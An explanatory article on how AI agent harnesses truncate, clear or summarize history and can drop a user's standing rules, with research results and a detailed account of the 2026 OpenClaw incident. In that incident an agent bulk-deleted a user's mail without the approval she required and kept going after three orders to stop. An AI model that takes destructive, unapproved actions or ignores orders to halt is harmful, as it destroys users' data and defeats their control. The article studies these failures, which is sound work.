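# How long-running AI agents lose key facts from their context, and how researchers check what an agent still knew when it acted

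## What an agent sees at each step, and how a fact can go missing

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs tools for it, such as a command line, a web browser or a mailbox. The model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and an agent that works for hours produces far more than that. As the record of the work grows, the software shortens it by deleting old text, summarizing it or moving it into files. Sometimes this removes a fact that should have guided a later action. Researchers want to know how these losses happen and how to check afterwards whether the text the model read when it acted still contained the fact.

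### The inbox incident of February 2026

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, who ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. On 23 February 2026 she wrote on X that the agent had bulk-deleted mail from her inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

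Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog and described one screenshot, in which the agent runs commands to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asks what is going on. She tells it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, wording it differently each time, but the commands continue. She ended the run by going to the Mac mini and killing the processes.

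Accounts differ on how much mail the agent removed. The agent's later apology mentioned hundreds of emails, some trashed and some archived, while Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the deletions, because it comes from Yue's own explanation. She wrote that the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the step in which the software replaces older conversation with a summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. Her explanation is plausible, but some of the press repeated it as established fact. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* stated that the summary had omitted her instruction, while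 the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more carefully attributed that explanation to Yue. In a laboratory re-creation reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. This shows that compaction can lead to such deletions, but not that it did so on Yue's machine.

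OpenClaw may well have saved a transcript that would show whether the instruction survived. OpenClaw's *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)* (2026) described saved transcripts and compaction by 12 January 2026. According to the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation, the transcript is stored on the host computer and holds the conversation, the tool calls and the text of each compaction summary. Neither the press accounts nor the database entry includes the transcript, and it may be gone unless Yue kept a copy, because the July version clears out stale sessions after 30 days by default.

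Her explanation also does not account for everything. A commenter on X suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had deleted every such line she could find in its configuration files, might have missed one, and had not worked that part out. The loss of an early instruction also cannot explain what happened after 6:01 PM, because her orders to stop were among the newest messages in the conversation and OpenClaw's compaction leaves recent messages intact. Those orders may not have reached the model before it issued its next command, but the published material does not establish whether they did. Tom's Hardware reported readers' point that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command, and none of her three messages consisted of that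 word alone.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post drew close to 10 million views. It also reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, demanded an end-to-end audit showing what went wrong in such cases and who is responsible. Such an audit has to start from what the model receives at each step.

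### The agent loop

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often a little shorter than an English word. A model keeps nothing from one response to the next except what it learned in training, so anything else it needs to take into account must be in the text it receives for that response.

The harness, the software around the model, supplies this text. At each step it sends the model fixed instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the latest request. The model returns a message, which may contain a tool call, such as a command that lists twenty emails. The harness runs the command, adds the result (the tool output) to the record and sends the model a new text that includes it. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with instructions, messages, tool calls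 and tool outputs in order.

Users may write very little of a trajectory. Wang and colleagues collected coding-agent runs of roughly 100,000 tokens each. The runs averaged about 230 turns, only one of them written by the user. Any rule the user set was in that turn, and everything after it was the agent's messages and tool output. Reading an inbox also fills the record with text the user didn't write, since every email the agent opens is added in full.

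The limit on all this is the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can read for one response. Not all of it is free for the history. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, calculates what remains as

$$B_{\text{effective}} = W_{\text{backend}} - T_{\text{fixed overhead}} - T_{\text{reserved output}}$$

where $W_{\text{backend}}$ is the model's advertised window, the fixed overhead comprises the system instructions, tool descriptions and final request, and the reserved output is the room kept for the model's answer. With a window of 128,000 tokens, an overhead of 20,000 and 8,000 tokens reserved for the answer, 100,000 remain for everything that has happened so far.

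Once the history outgrows that space, the harness has three ways to shorten it:

- **Truncation** removes parts of the history by a fixed rule, such as age or type, and leaves the rest as it was.
- **Compaction** replaces a span of the history with a shorter summary, which a language model usually writes.
- **External memory** moves information into files, databases or notes outside the context window, from which the agent can fetch it later.

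According to its July 2026 documentation, OpenClaw compacts the conversation when the model's provider rejects a request as too long, or when the running token count exceeds the context window minus a reserve. The reserve is 20,000 tokens by default, and the harness keeps about the last 20,000 tokens of conversation word for word. For a model with a 200,000-token window, compaction would start at 180,000 tokens and turn roughly the first 160,000 into a summary. A session on a small test inbox might never get that far. If Yue's explanation is right, her weeks of successful trials tested the agent only in sessions without compaction, where her instruction was not at risk of being lost.

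### From history to decision state

Santos-Grueiro puts the arrangement into one line:

$$a_t = M(E(H_t))$$

Here $H_t$ is the raw history up to step $t$, and $E$ is the part of the harness that selects, cuts, summarizes and reorders that history. Its output, $E(H_t)$, is the decision state, the exact text the model receives at that step. $M$ is the model, and $a_t$ is the action it returns. In many agents, $E$ is a few lines of truncation logic and a summarization prompt.

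Suppose that two histories, $H$ and $H'$, differ only in that the user laid down a rule in $H$ and not in $H'$, and that the harness shortens both to the same text, so that $E(H) = E(H')$. The model then receives identical input in the two cases, and the probability of every possible action is identical too. The rule in $H$ cannot have restrained anything. "The user told it not to" is therefore a statement about the history, and a claim about what the model did with the instruction needs the decision state. This is easy to overlook for someone who opens a trajectory after the fact, because the rule is right there near the top. (Logs do not always preserve the decision state, and recovering it is a task in its own right.)

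The same line applies to the agent's apology. After Yue had killed the processes, she asked the agent whether it remembered that she had told it not to act until she approved. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This reply is another output $a_t$, at a later $t$, and its decision state contained the rule because Yue's question restated it, whatever the earlier states had contained. The reply is therefore hardly any evidence about the text the model had received while it was deleting mail, even though it reads like a confession to having known the rule all along.

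### Eviction, weakening and misbinding

A key fact is information that would change what a well-behaved agent does at a later step. The most important kind in this literature is the standing instruction, which is meant to hold for the rest of a session. Wang and colleagues call it a side constraint, and Santos-Grueiro uses the term "trusted policies". His running example is an agent that maintains a software repository under the rule "do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds". Release artifacts are the finished files that a project ships to its users. Pull-request comments, test logs and cleanup requests pile up after the rule, and the last is a neutral request to finish the cleanup and report. By then, the rule may have failed to reach the agent in any of three ways.

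**Eviction** means the rule is absent from the decision state. The model reads about the cleanup and the files, but nothing it reads restricts deletion.

In **weakening**, a version of the rule survives but permits more than the original did. Santos-Grueiro's example is a summary that tells the agent to clean up artifacts "when appropriate". The summary still mentions the artifacts but omits verification Z, so an agent can delete the files because they look old without breaking its version of the rule. The surviving version is sound if it forbids every action that the original forbade. "Never delete release artifacts" passes this test, although it is stricter than what the user asked for. Santos-Grueiro treats the extra strictness as a loss of usefulness, separate from weakening. A close paraphrase also passes, so searching for the original wording would be the wrong check.

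In **misbinding**, the wording of a fact survives but comes to refer to the wrong thing. The summary may preserve the rule in full while "verification Z" now points to a check that succeeded on a different build, or the rule may cover "this repository" after the agent has moved to another one. Pronouns and phrases such as "the previous result" make this error more likely because they depend on surrounding text that the harness may have removed. Misbinding is the least well documented of these failures, and Santos-Grueiro concedes that it has the weakest empirical signal in his experiments.

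It is unclear whether the inbox incident was eviction or weakening. According to Yue and The Daily Star, the summary dropped her instruction, which is eviction. The writer at Tom's Hardware thought the agent had half-remembered the order after a lossy compression, which is closer to weakening. We could only tell which it was by reading the summary itself.

### Three readings of a broken rule

Suppose an agent deleted the release artifacts even though Z never succeeded, and the trajectory shows the rule near the top. The deletion has three possible explanations.

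**The rule was absent.** It had dropped out of the decision state, or only a weakened or misbound version was left. In this case the deletion cannot tell an obedient model from a disobedient one. Take two models that behave alike when they have no rule, one of which would respect the rule if it had it while the other would not. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{deletes} \mid \text{would obey, rule absent})}{P(\text{deletes} \mid \text{would not obey, rule absent})} = 1$$

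and an observer who sees the deletion has no reason to shift belief towards either. The deletion may still count against the model on other grounds. One could fairly expect an agent to hesitate before it trashes hundreds of emails even if nobody has told it to wait. That is a complaint about its default caution, though, and not about defiance of an instruction.

**The rule was present but unused.** It was in the decision state, perhaps in the middle of a long text, but did not affect the action. This is a reliability failure in the model, whereas an eviction is a fault in the harness. The model did not choose to break the rule, because it did not take the rule into account, but the failure may be just as dangerous as a deliberate violation to the person whose files are gone.

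**The rule was used and overridden.** The model considered the rule, recognized that it applied to this deletion, and deleted the files anyway. The action bears directly on intent only in this case, because the model put something else ahead of the rule. Researchers still have to find out what that was, and the reason may be innocent. If Yue had indeed missed a line telling the agent to be proactive, the model may have had two instructions from the same person and followed the wrong one. A model that consults the rule but wrongly concludes that Z has succeeded has made a mistake about Z rather than overridden the rule.

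Some papers conflate these readings. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, classes rogue behaviour as an internal alignment failure and lists among its common causes "instruction amnesia", the loss of an instruction when the agent compresses its history. Its example is a summary that omits "Do not delete any emails". In terms of $a_t = M(E(H_t))$, the fault is in $E$, and a perfectly aligned $M$ would have received the same defective text. Calling the result an alignment failure is defensible if "alignment" refers to the whole agent, including the harness, but the result is not evidence about the model's aims.

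A missing rule does not by itself explain a violation. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials with five models, and in 20 of them the harness had removed or damaged the rule. No model proposed a forbidden action in any of the 90 trials, even though a tool that could carry one out was always available. The tool descriptions still held indirect hints of the rule, which may have helped. To attribute a violation to the missing rule, researchers would also want to know whether the same model would have held back at the same step with the rule restored.

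## Removing old text by rule: truncation and cleared tool outputs

Truncation follows a fixed rule and needs no language model, so the same history always yields the same shortened text. Anyone who has the rule and the trajectory can therefore work out what the model still had in its context. But the rule doesn't depend on what a message means, so it can remove a standing instruction like any other message.

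### Cutting by age and position

The simplest rule drops the oldest turns until the text fits. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, implement it by deleting the oldest whole messages until the history reaches a target size. Their version does not keep a tool call together with its output, so the remaining text can begin with the result of a command that has been deleted. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, call this kind of cutting "semantically blind" because it can drop the tool call that defined a variable the agent is still using. Users also tend to give standing instructions at the start, so "do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds" is among the first messages to be deleted, possibly long before the cleanup it was meant to govern.

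Another truncation method keeps the first and last turns and drops the middle. If a harness keeps the first two and last six turns of a 30-turn session, it removes turns 3 to 24. The model can still read a rule from the opening message, but it loses a rule the user added at turn 10 and any findings from the middle turns. If verification Z failed at turn 12, the model can read the rule and the cleanup request but not the result that determines whether the rule allows the cleanup.

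Semenov and Dorofeev choose which text to protect based on who wrote it as well as where it appears. Their harness never deletes the opening section or any later message from the user, and if it cannot meet the budget without cutting user messages, it reports the problem. The agent has to label its work as it goes so the harness can identify what is safe to drop, and a wrong label can make the agent lose information it still needs.

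### Clearing old tool outputs

Most of the bulk is in the tool outputs. They made up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn of the coding agent SWE-agent, according to Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*. For search agents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, put the share at over 85% by the end of a run. Many harnesses therefore leave the conversation alone and replace only the old tool outputs with a short placeholder, a method that papers call observation masking or tool-result clearing. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' version, the model about to take turn $t$ receives the following in place of the output $o_i$ from turn $i$:

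$$o'_i = \begin{cases} \text{placeholder} & \text{if } i < t - M \\ o_i & \text{if } i \ge t - M \end{cases}$$

In the main setting, $M = 10$, the model's context at turn 50 contains the full outputs of turns 40 to 49 and placeholders for those of turns 1 to 39.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, prunes its history by counting tokens instead of turns, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes. After every model response, the harness goes backwards through the history. It leaves the last exchange unchanged and keeps recent tool outputs up to a total of 40,000 tokens. It replaces older outputs with "Old tool result content cleared", but only if this frees at least 20,000 tokens. The tool's name and call arguments stay in place.

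If a session holds 55,000 tokens of tool output, excluding the last exchange, pruning would free only 15,000, so the agent keeps everything. At 75,000 tokens, pruning frees 35,000 and leaves the latest 40,000. How long an output stays in context depends on how much tool output the agent has read since. An output may remain after a hundred short commands, but a single 40,000-token log can cause all earlier outputs to be removed.

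Suppose the agent opened the repository's release guide, found the rule about verification Z, and then ran Z, which failed. OpenCode has since cleared both outputs. The model can still see that it opened the guide and ran Z, with the exact path and command, along with anything it wrote at the time. It can no longer read the rule or the output showing that Z failed. If it wrote "Z failed, so the artifacts have to stay", that sentence is still there. If it moved on to the next command without comment, the decision state shows that Z ran but not that it failed. This is arguably worse than having no trace of Z, because the model may take the check as done.

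The same rule would have survived if the user had typed it into the chat, because clearing does not remove the user's messages. Yue typed hers, so clearing alone could not have removed it. A rule that the agent reads in a file, an email or a web page is a tool output, so it can be cleared. Zhang and colleagues call an output "stale" once it is older than the last few turns, but they note that it may become useful again if the agent changes its plan. Their harness does not clear error messages, so the agent can still debug, and it lets the agent reopen a page whose text has been cleared.

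Clearing tool outputs slows the growth of the history but doesn't stop it, since the calls, the model's own messages and the placeholders continue to pile up, so a harness needs a fallback. The harness in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) clears the oldest outputs until the text is below half the limit, then removes the model's reasoning from the oldest turns, and drops entire turns only if the prompt still does not fit. Satish and colleagues' clearing rule falls back on plain truncation, which can delete recent outputs that the rule had kept. OpenCode has a separate summarization step for when the conversation exceeds the usable window, and Claude Code also tries measures that take less computation before it asks for a summary, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Whether a user's message survives in a harness that clears tool outputs therefore depends on which fallbacks ran.

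### Usable budget and pressure

How soon any of this starts depends on the room left for the history after the fixed overhead and the reserved output. Santos-Grueiro measures how crowded that room is with a ratio he calls normalized pressure:

$$\rho = \frac{T_{\text{candidate data}}}{B_{\text{data}}}$$

The numerator is the number of tokens of history that could be included in the context. The denominator is the number of tokens available for that history after the harness sets aside space for the rules in force. If $\rho$ is at most 1, all the history fits. If $\rho$ is greater than 1, the harness has to reduce the history by at least a fraction $1 - 1/\rho$, either by removing text or by shortening it.

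Suppose an agent with many tools runs on a model with an advertised window of 200,000 tokens. It might use 36,000 tokens for system instructions and tool descriptions and reserve 32,000 for the answer, which leaves 132,000. The rules in force take another 2,000, so $B_{\text{data}}$ is 130,000. For a history of 195,000 tokens, $\rho$ is therefore 1.5, and a third of the history has to be removed even though it is shorter than the advertised window.

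Developers may also cap the context far below the model's window. Semenov and Dorofeev set the cap at 80,000 tokens, about 30% of the windows of the models they tested. If that cap applied to the whole prompt, the agent in the example would have 42,000 tokens for its history, $\rho$ would be about 4.6, and nearly four fifths of the history would have to be removed.

### What happened to rules under pressure

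Santos-Grueiro tested how overflow affects rules using 25 synthetic traces, modelled on five kinds of agent setup, with pressures from about 0.5 to 4. He checked whether the rules in force reached the decision state. Every method preserved them in the five traces below overflow. In overflow, plain truncation and a rolling summary (one that the harness keeps updating) each failed in 7 of 10 moderate cases and in all 10 severe ones. The shortening logic originally configured for each setup failed in 3 of the moderate cases and 4 of the severe ones. Methods that reserved space for the rules before adding other text, for instance by copying the rules in word for word, preserved them in all 25 traces.

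Even a very small overflow can be enough to lose or distort a rule. In a recorded document-review session, all the rules survived at $\rho = 0.179$, but at $\rho = 1.013$ truncation lost one of them and the rolling summary attached one to the wrong object. These are constructed cases and a handful of local recordings, so "7 of 10" describes what the methods do once text overflows and doesn't estimate how often agents in use lose a rule.

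Santos-Grueiro then tested real histories, using 1,672 snapshots from 90 customer-service tasks run with AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and 324 snapshots from five coding sessions run with OpenHands, a coding agent. He replayed each snapshot with a rule placed either in protected system text or in an early conversation message, and increased the pressure in steps. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule survived.

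| Shortening method | Place of the rule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | system text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | early message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | early message | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, head and tail | early message | 43% | 26% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
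| OpenHands, rolling removal | system text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling removal | early message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarizing | early message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether the rule survived depended on where it was placed, because these methods shorten only the conversation. The system text is part of the fixed overhead, so it stays in context however long the conversation gets. The same rule in an early message is old conversation history and can be removed. The user may consider it binding for the whole session, but nothing in the harness marks it as binding.

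The AutoGen rows also show that the rule can be lost at a pressure below 1, since a method can have a tighter limit of its own. The message buffer stays at 16%, as one would expect from a limit that counts messages rather than tokens. Keeping the start of the conversation did not preserve the rule either, presumably because an early message can still fall outside the part the method keeps. With OpenHands' summarizing method, the rule survived at $\rho = 1$ in a weakened form.

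None of the original sessions came close to overflowing. The highest pressure Santos-Grueiro recorded was 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands, so he had to raise it artificially. He also added the rule to the conversation for the test, and used recorded lengths and a rough word count instead of the models' own tokenizers. The replay is good evidence of how these methods treat a rule based on its position, but it doesn't show how often rules are at risk in real sessions. Satish and colleagues cite evidence that real sessions do overflow. In a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, those that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens served. Nobody seems to know how many of them had a user's rule only in the part that the harness could cut.

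System text is safe only if developers leave it whole, and they have a reason to shorten it because it uses tokens at every step. Hou and Yang (2026), in *Control Under Compression*, cut the system instructions of nine agents to various lengths and ran the agents on 225 tasks with three Qwen models. With the full instructions, the agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs. Success fell to 55.4% when Hou and Yang kept only the first 75% of the text, but was 92.7% when a language model rewrote the instructions to fit the same length. The drop came from where they cut rather than from using a fixed rule, since another fixed rule, which selected whole sections by type, reached 92.4%. At 35% of the original length, selecting sections gave 47.0% success and the rewrite gave 19.9%.

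### Removal compared with summarization

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared clearing old tool outputs with summarizing the history, which can carry over something from every part of it. They tested five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Clearing replaced tool outputs older than ten turns with placeholders. For summarizing, a model condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten in full. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest model they used, clearing solved 54.8% of the issues at \$0.61 each, and summarizing solved 53.8% at \$0.64. Leaving the history untouched solved 53.4% at \$1.29.

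Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that summaries bring no consistent advantage over clearing old tool outputs, and that neither strategy significantly lowers the solve rate. In their own results, however, the solve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with clearing and to 31.4% with summaries, and they mark both drops as significant. Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with clearing. The researchers suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop.

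Later work mostly agrees that clearing works well, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes it as competitive with summarization. Salle and colleagues found that OpenCode's pruning performed close to its default summaries when frontier models had to replicate research papers, although they used pruning alongside summaries rather than in place of them. In the largest comparison, which Satish and colleagues conducted with nearly 35,000 runs on three open-weight models, the ranking of methods depended on the model. On SWE-bench tasks, a Qwen model solved 53.7% with cleared outputs, 44.3% with truncation and 42.0% with a free-form summary of the whole history, compared with 53.0% with nothing removed. Devstral solved 55.7% with either truncation or the full history, and 52.7% with the summary.

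Clearing can also remove evidence that a capable model would have used. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised one mid-sized search agent's accuracy by 11.7 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 72.8% to 68.0% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for web-browsing agents. Satish and colleagues tried 12 shortening policies with the Qwen model on command-line tasks, and 11 of them lowered its score by between 5 and 13 points. They suspect that a coding agent can recover what it needs from the code, while command-line work depends more on earlier outputs.

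These comparisons can't show whether removal or summarization is safer for a user's standing rules, because the experiments never put such rules at risk. Both of Lindenbauer and colleagues' strategies kept the system prompt and the user's original task word for word, and so did every policy that Satish and colleagues tested. Salle and colleagues point out that a rule in the task prompt therefore could not get lost in Lindenbauer and colleagues' study. The comparisons cover only the loss of old tool outputs and reasoning. OpenCode's default summarization does put a user's rules at risk, because the summary replaces the whole conversation, including the user's first message. A rule in that message survives only if the summary restates it.

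## What a single summary keeps and what it drops

Unlike truncation by age, a summary can keep a rule from any point in the history. But the language model that writes the summary may leave out a short rule even when there is plenty of room for it. In tests, single summaries kept between 0% and 98% of users' standing instructions.

### One compaction, step by step

Compaction starts when the history reaches a set length. Wang and colleagues write the condition as

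$$\ell(H_t) \ge \alpha L_{\max}$$

where $\ell(H_t)$ is the length of the history in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the context window and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the window that triggers compaction. With a window of 128,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.8$, the trigger is 102,400 tokens. Most harnesses wait until the window is 90–95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. In Inspect, the model-testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, the default is 0.9, as UK AISI's *Compaction* documents. Other systems use a fixed count. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide to running Claude on Amazon's cloud, gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000.

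The harness then sends the history to a language model, usually the one doing the task, with instructions to summarize it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the models condensed histories of 100,000 tokens into roughly 350 to 860 tokens, or about a page of text. Compaction may remove less in everyday use. In the GitHub Copilot trace that Satish and colleagues cite, the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context, compared with over 99% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

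Finally, the harness puts the summary, $\hat{H}_t = C(H_t)$, in place of the history it covers. In the notation $a_t = M(E(H_t))$, the summarizer $C$ is now part of $E$. Some systems let developers keep the last few turns word for word, so the summary replaces only the older ones. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes this option.

The full history often stays in storage, but most agents don't go back to it for a fresh summary because doing so is slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* estimates that turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would take about 26 minutes and cost about \$13, and the agent would have to do it again for every query. If the existing summary omits a rule, the rule stays missing unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it somewhere else.

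### What the prompts ask for

Summarization prompts differ in whether they mention the user's rules. The table compares three prompts from real systems with a variant that Wang and colleagues wrote for their tests.

| Prompt | What the summary should contain | Request for the user's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | Anything helpful for continuing, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned | None |
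| Pi, which OpenClaw uses | Goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps, critical context | A heading of its own |
| OpenCode's default | Work done, current work, files, next steps, user requests and constraints, technical decisions | One item in a list of six |
| Wang and colleagues' variant | The same as Anthropic's default | An added instruction to state every lasting requirement with its conditions |

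In its default prompt, Anthropic tells the model to write a summary that will let it make further progress on the task, and to "write down anything that would be helpful". A rule against deleting files may count as helpful, but the prompt doesn't mention such rules.

The Pi prompt has a section for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user". If OpenClaw used this prompt in February 2026, as Wang and colleagues assume in their re-creation, the summary that Yue blamed had a section where her instruction belonged. The model is supposed to write "(none)" there if the user mentioned no constraints. A summarizer that overlooks a rule could therefore write "(none)" when the user had given one, which is arguably worse than leaving the subject out.

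Developers can change these prompts. Anthropic recommends writing a custom prompt when the default summary drops something the agent needs later, though a developer may only discover the omission after the agent has gone wrong. With Claude on AWS, custom instructions replace the default prompt, so a developer who writes only "preserve the code snippets" also removes the request for the current state and next steps. UK AISI's software lets developers either replace the default prompt or add instructions to it.

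### Why no summary is safe for every question

A better prompt can't make a summary safe for everything the agent may later need. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short argument for this. Because a summary discards information, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \ne H_2$$

Suppose verification Z passed in history $H_1$ and failed in history $H_2$, but both summaries read "ran the release checks, then started the cleanup". If the agent later needs to know whether Z passed, the model cannot tell, because it receives the same input in both cases.

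Some different histories must share the same summary, because there are more possible histories than summaries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible texts of 100,000 tokens but only $10^{2{,}500}$ of 500 tokens. Most of these texts are gibberish, but sensible long histories surely also outnumber sensible short summaries. A longer summary reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

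*Context Compaction Theory* gives the exact trade-off between a summary's size and its error rate when the set of possible questions is known. It compares summarizing to a problem in which one person reads the history and sends a single message to a second person, who must then answer a question from the set, but the first person doesn't know which one. The length of the shortest message that keeps errors below a chosen rate is the problem's one-way communication complexity, and the paper proves that this equals the size of the smallest summary that achieves the same error rate.

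Its case study suggests that real summaries can fall far short of this limit. The researchers put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the result would be used only to check whether a given item was in the set. The answers after compaction were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure built for such checks, made far fewer errors at the same size. A control experiment traced the errors to information lost in compaction.

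Still, a user's rule is far shorter than a list of 15,000 items. "Do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds" takes up perhaps a dozen tokens, so it fits into even the shortest of these summaries. Chai and colleagues also exclude from their argument cases where it is known at compaction time what will matter later. A standing instruction is close to such a case, because the user has said that it will apply to later steps. The argument proves that a summary must lose something, but it gives no reason to expect the loss to include the rule, so experiments are needed to find out whether summaries do lose rules.

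### The CONPACT tests

The broadest experiment is CONPACT, a test suite by Wang and colleagues that an earlier version of their paper called COMPINT. They wrote 15 standing instructions, three for each of five types:

- **Action:** what the agent may do, such as drafting emails but never sending them.
- **Information:** what it may read or reveal, such as never giving the user's name.
- **Process:** how it should work, such as searching the web before every answer.
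- **Preference:** which of several valid options it should pick, such as metric units.
- **Output:** the form of its replies, such as bullet points only.

They then added each instruction to 50 long histories in each of three scenarios, which gave 750 cases per scenario. Each chat history joined an average of 128 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each tool-use history joined about seven agent runs, and each research history was a single run with one user message. All the histories were about 100,000 tokens long. In the standard setting, the instruction appeared once, at the end of the first user message, after the words "For the rest of this session".

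After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the shortened text still contained the instruction. A paraphrase counted, but a vaguely similar theme did not. A human annotator labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed with it on all 50. The table gives the share of instructions that survived.

| Shortening method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
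| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report that the methods retained only 17% of the instructions on average. This is the unweighted mean of the 24 results in the table. It describes the set fairly but is a poor guide to any one method, because the methods differ so much. The first two don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, and the other, LLMLingua-2, deletes individual tokens that a small model rates as dispensable. The four setups with open-weight summarizers average about 9%, and the two with GPT-5.4-mini about 50%, even though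 GPT-5.4-mini condensed longer histories of 220,000 tokens. GPT-5.4-mini was also tested on fewer cases, 300 per scenario.

The effect of the prompt depended on the scenario. In tool use and research, the Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints, beat Anthropic's default for both models that Wang and colleagues tested. In the chat histories it did worse, and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 28.3% to 6.7%. It is unclear why. Each chat history joins many separate conversations on similar topics, so a model may have trouble telling which requests still apply, but that would affect both prompts.

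Retention was much higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-use scenario. As the histories grew, the summaries lengthened much less than the histories did. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 672 tokens to summarize 10,000 tokens of tool use and 857 tokens to summarize 100,000.

Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, found the same pattern with four open-weight models. When the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the summaries grew only threefold. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference. They suspect the models learned a typical summary length in training.

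Cim and colleagues also had each model summarize the same history ten times with the same prompt. At 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation of gpt-oss-120b's summary lengths was about 20% of their mean. At 96,000 tokens it was 69%, and the summaries were also less alike in content. The histories contained question-answering material rather than rules, but the result suggests that chance plays a part in whether a rule survives, and therefore that one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

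An instruction's position also affected whether the summary kept it. When gpt-oss-120b summarized tool-use histories with the Pi prompt, it retained 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last user message. Users who set out their rules at the start, as most people would, were therefore the most likely to lose them. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to distance, because the summarization prompt comes after the history and is closest to the latest messages. They checked this by halving the histories to 50,000 tokens, which brings an early instruction much closer to the prompt but hardly moves a late one. Retention rose to 59% for the first message and 70% for the middle, and was almost unchanged at 81% for the last.

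Repeating an instruction in the chat histories improved retention, but most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions, and retention levelled off at around 30 repetitions. Wording also made a difference. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b retained 9.1% of plainly worded instructions in the tool-use histories. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, adding "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22.0%, and adding both raised it to 24.1%. Adding emphasis takes little effort and seems worthwhile, but even with both phrases, about three quarters of the instructions were lost.

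Wang and colleagues had planted these instructions in unrelated histories, so they also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues. One told the developer to ignore certain runtime errors. They paired each constraint with a coding agent's attempt to resolve that issue, a run of roughly 100,000 tokens. The best method was again gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, which retained 28.6% of these constraints. The other open-weight summarizers retained between 21% and 27%.

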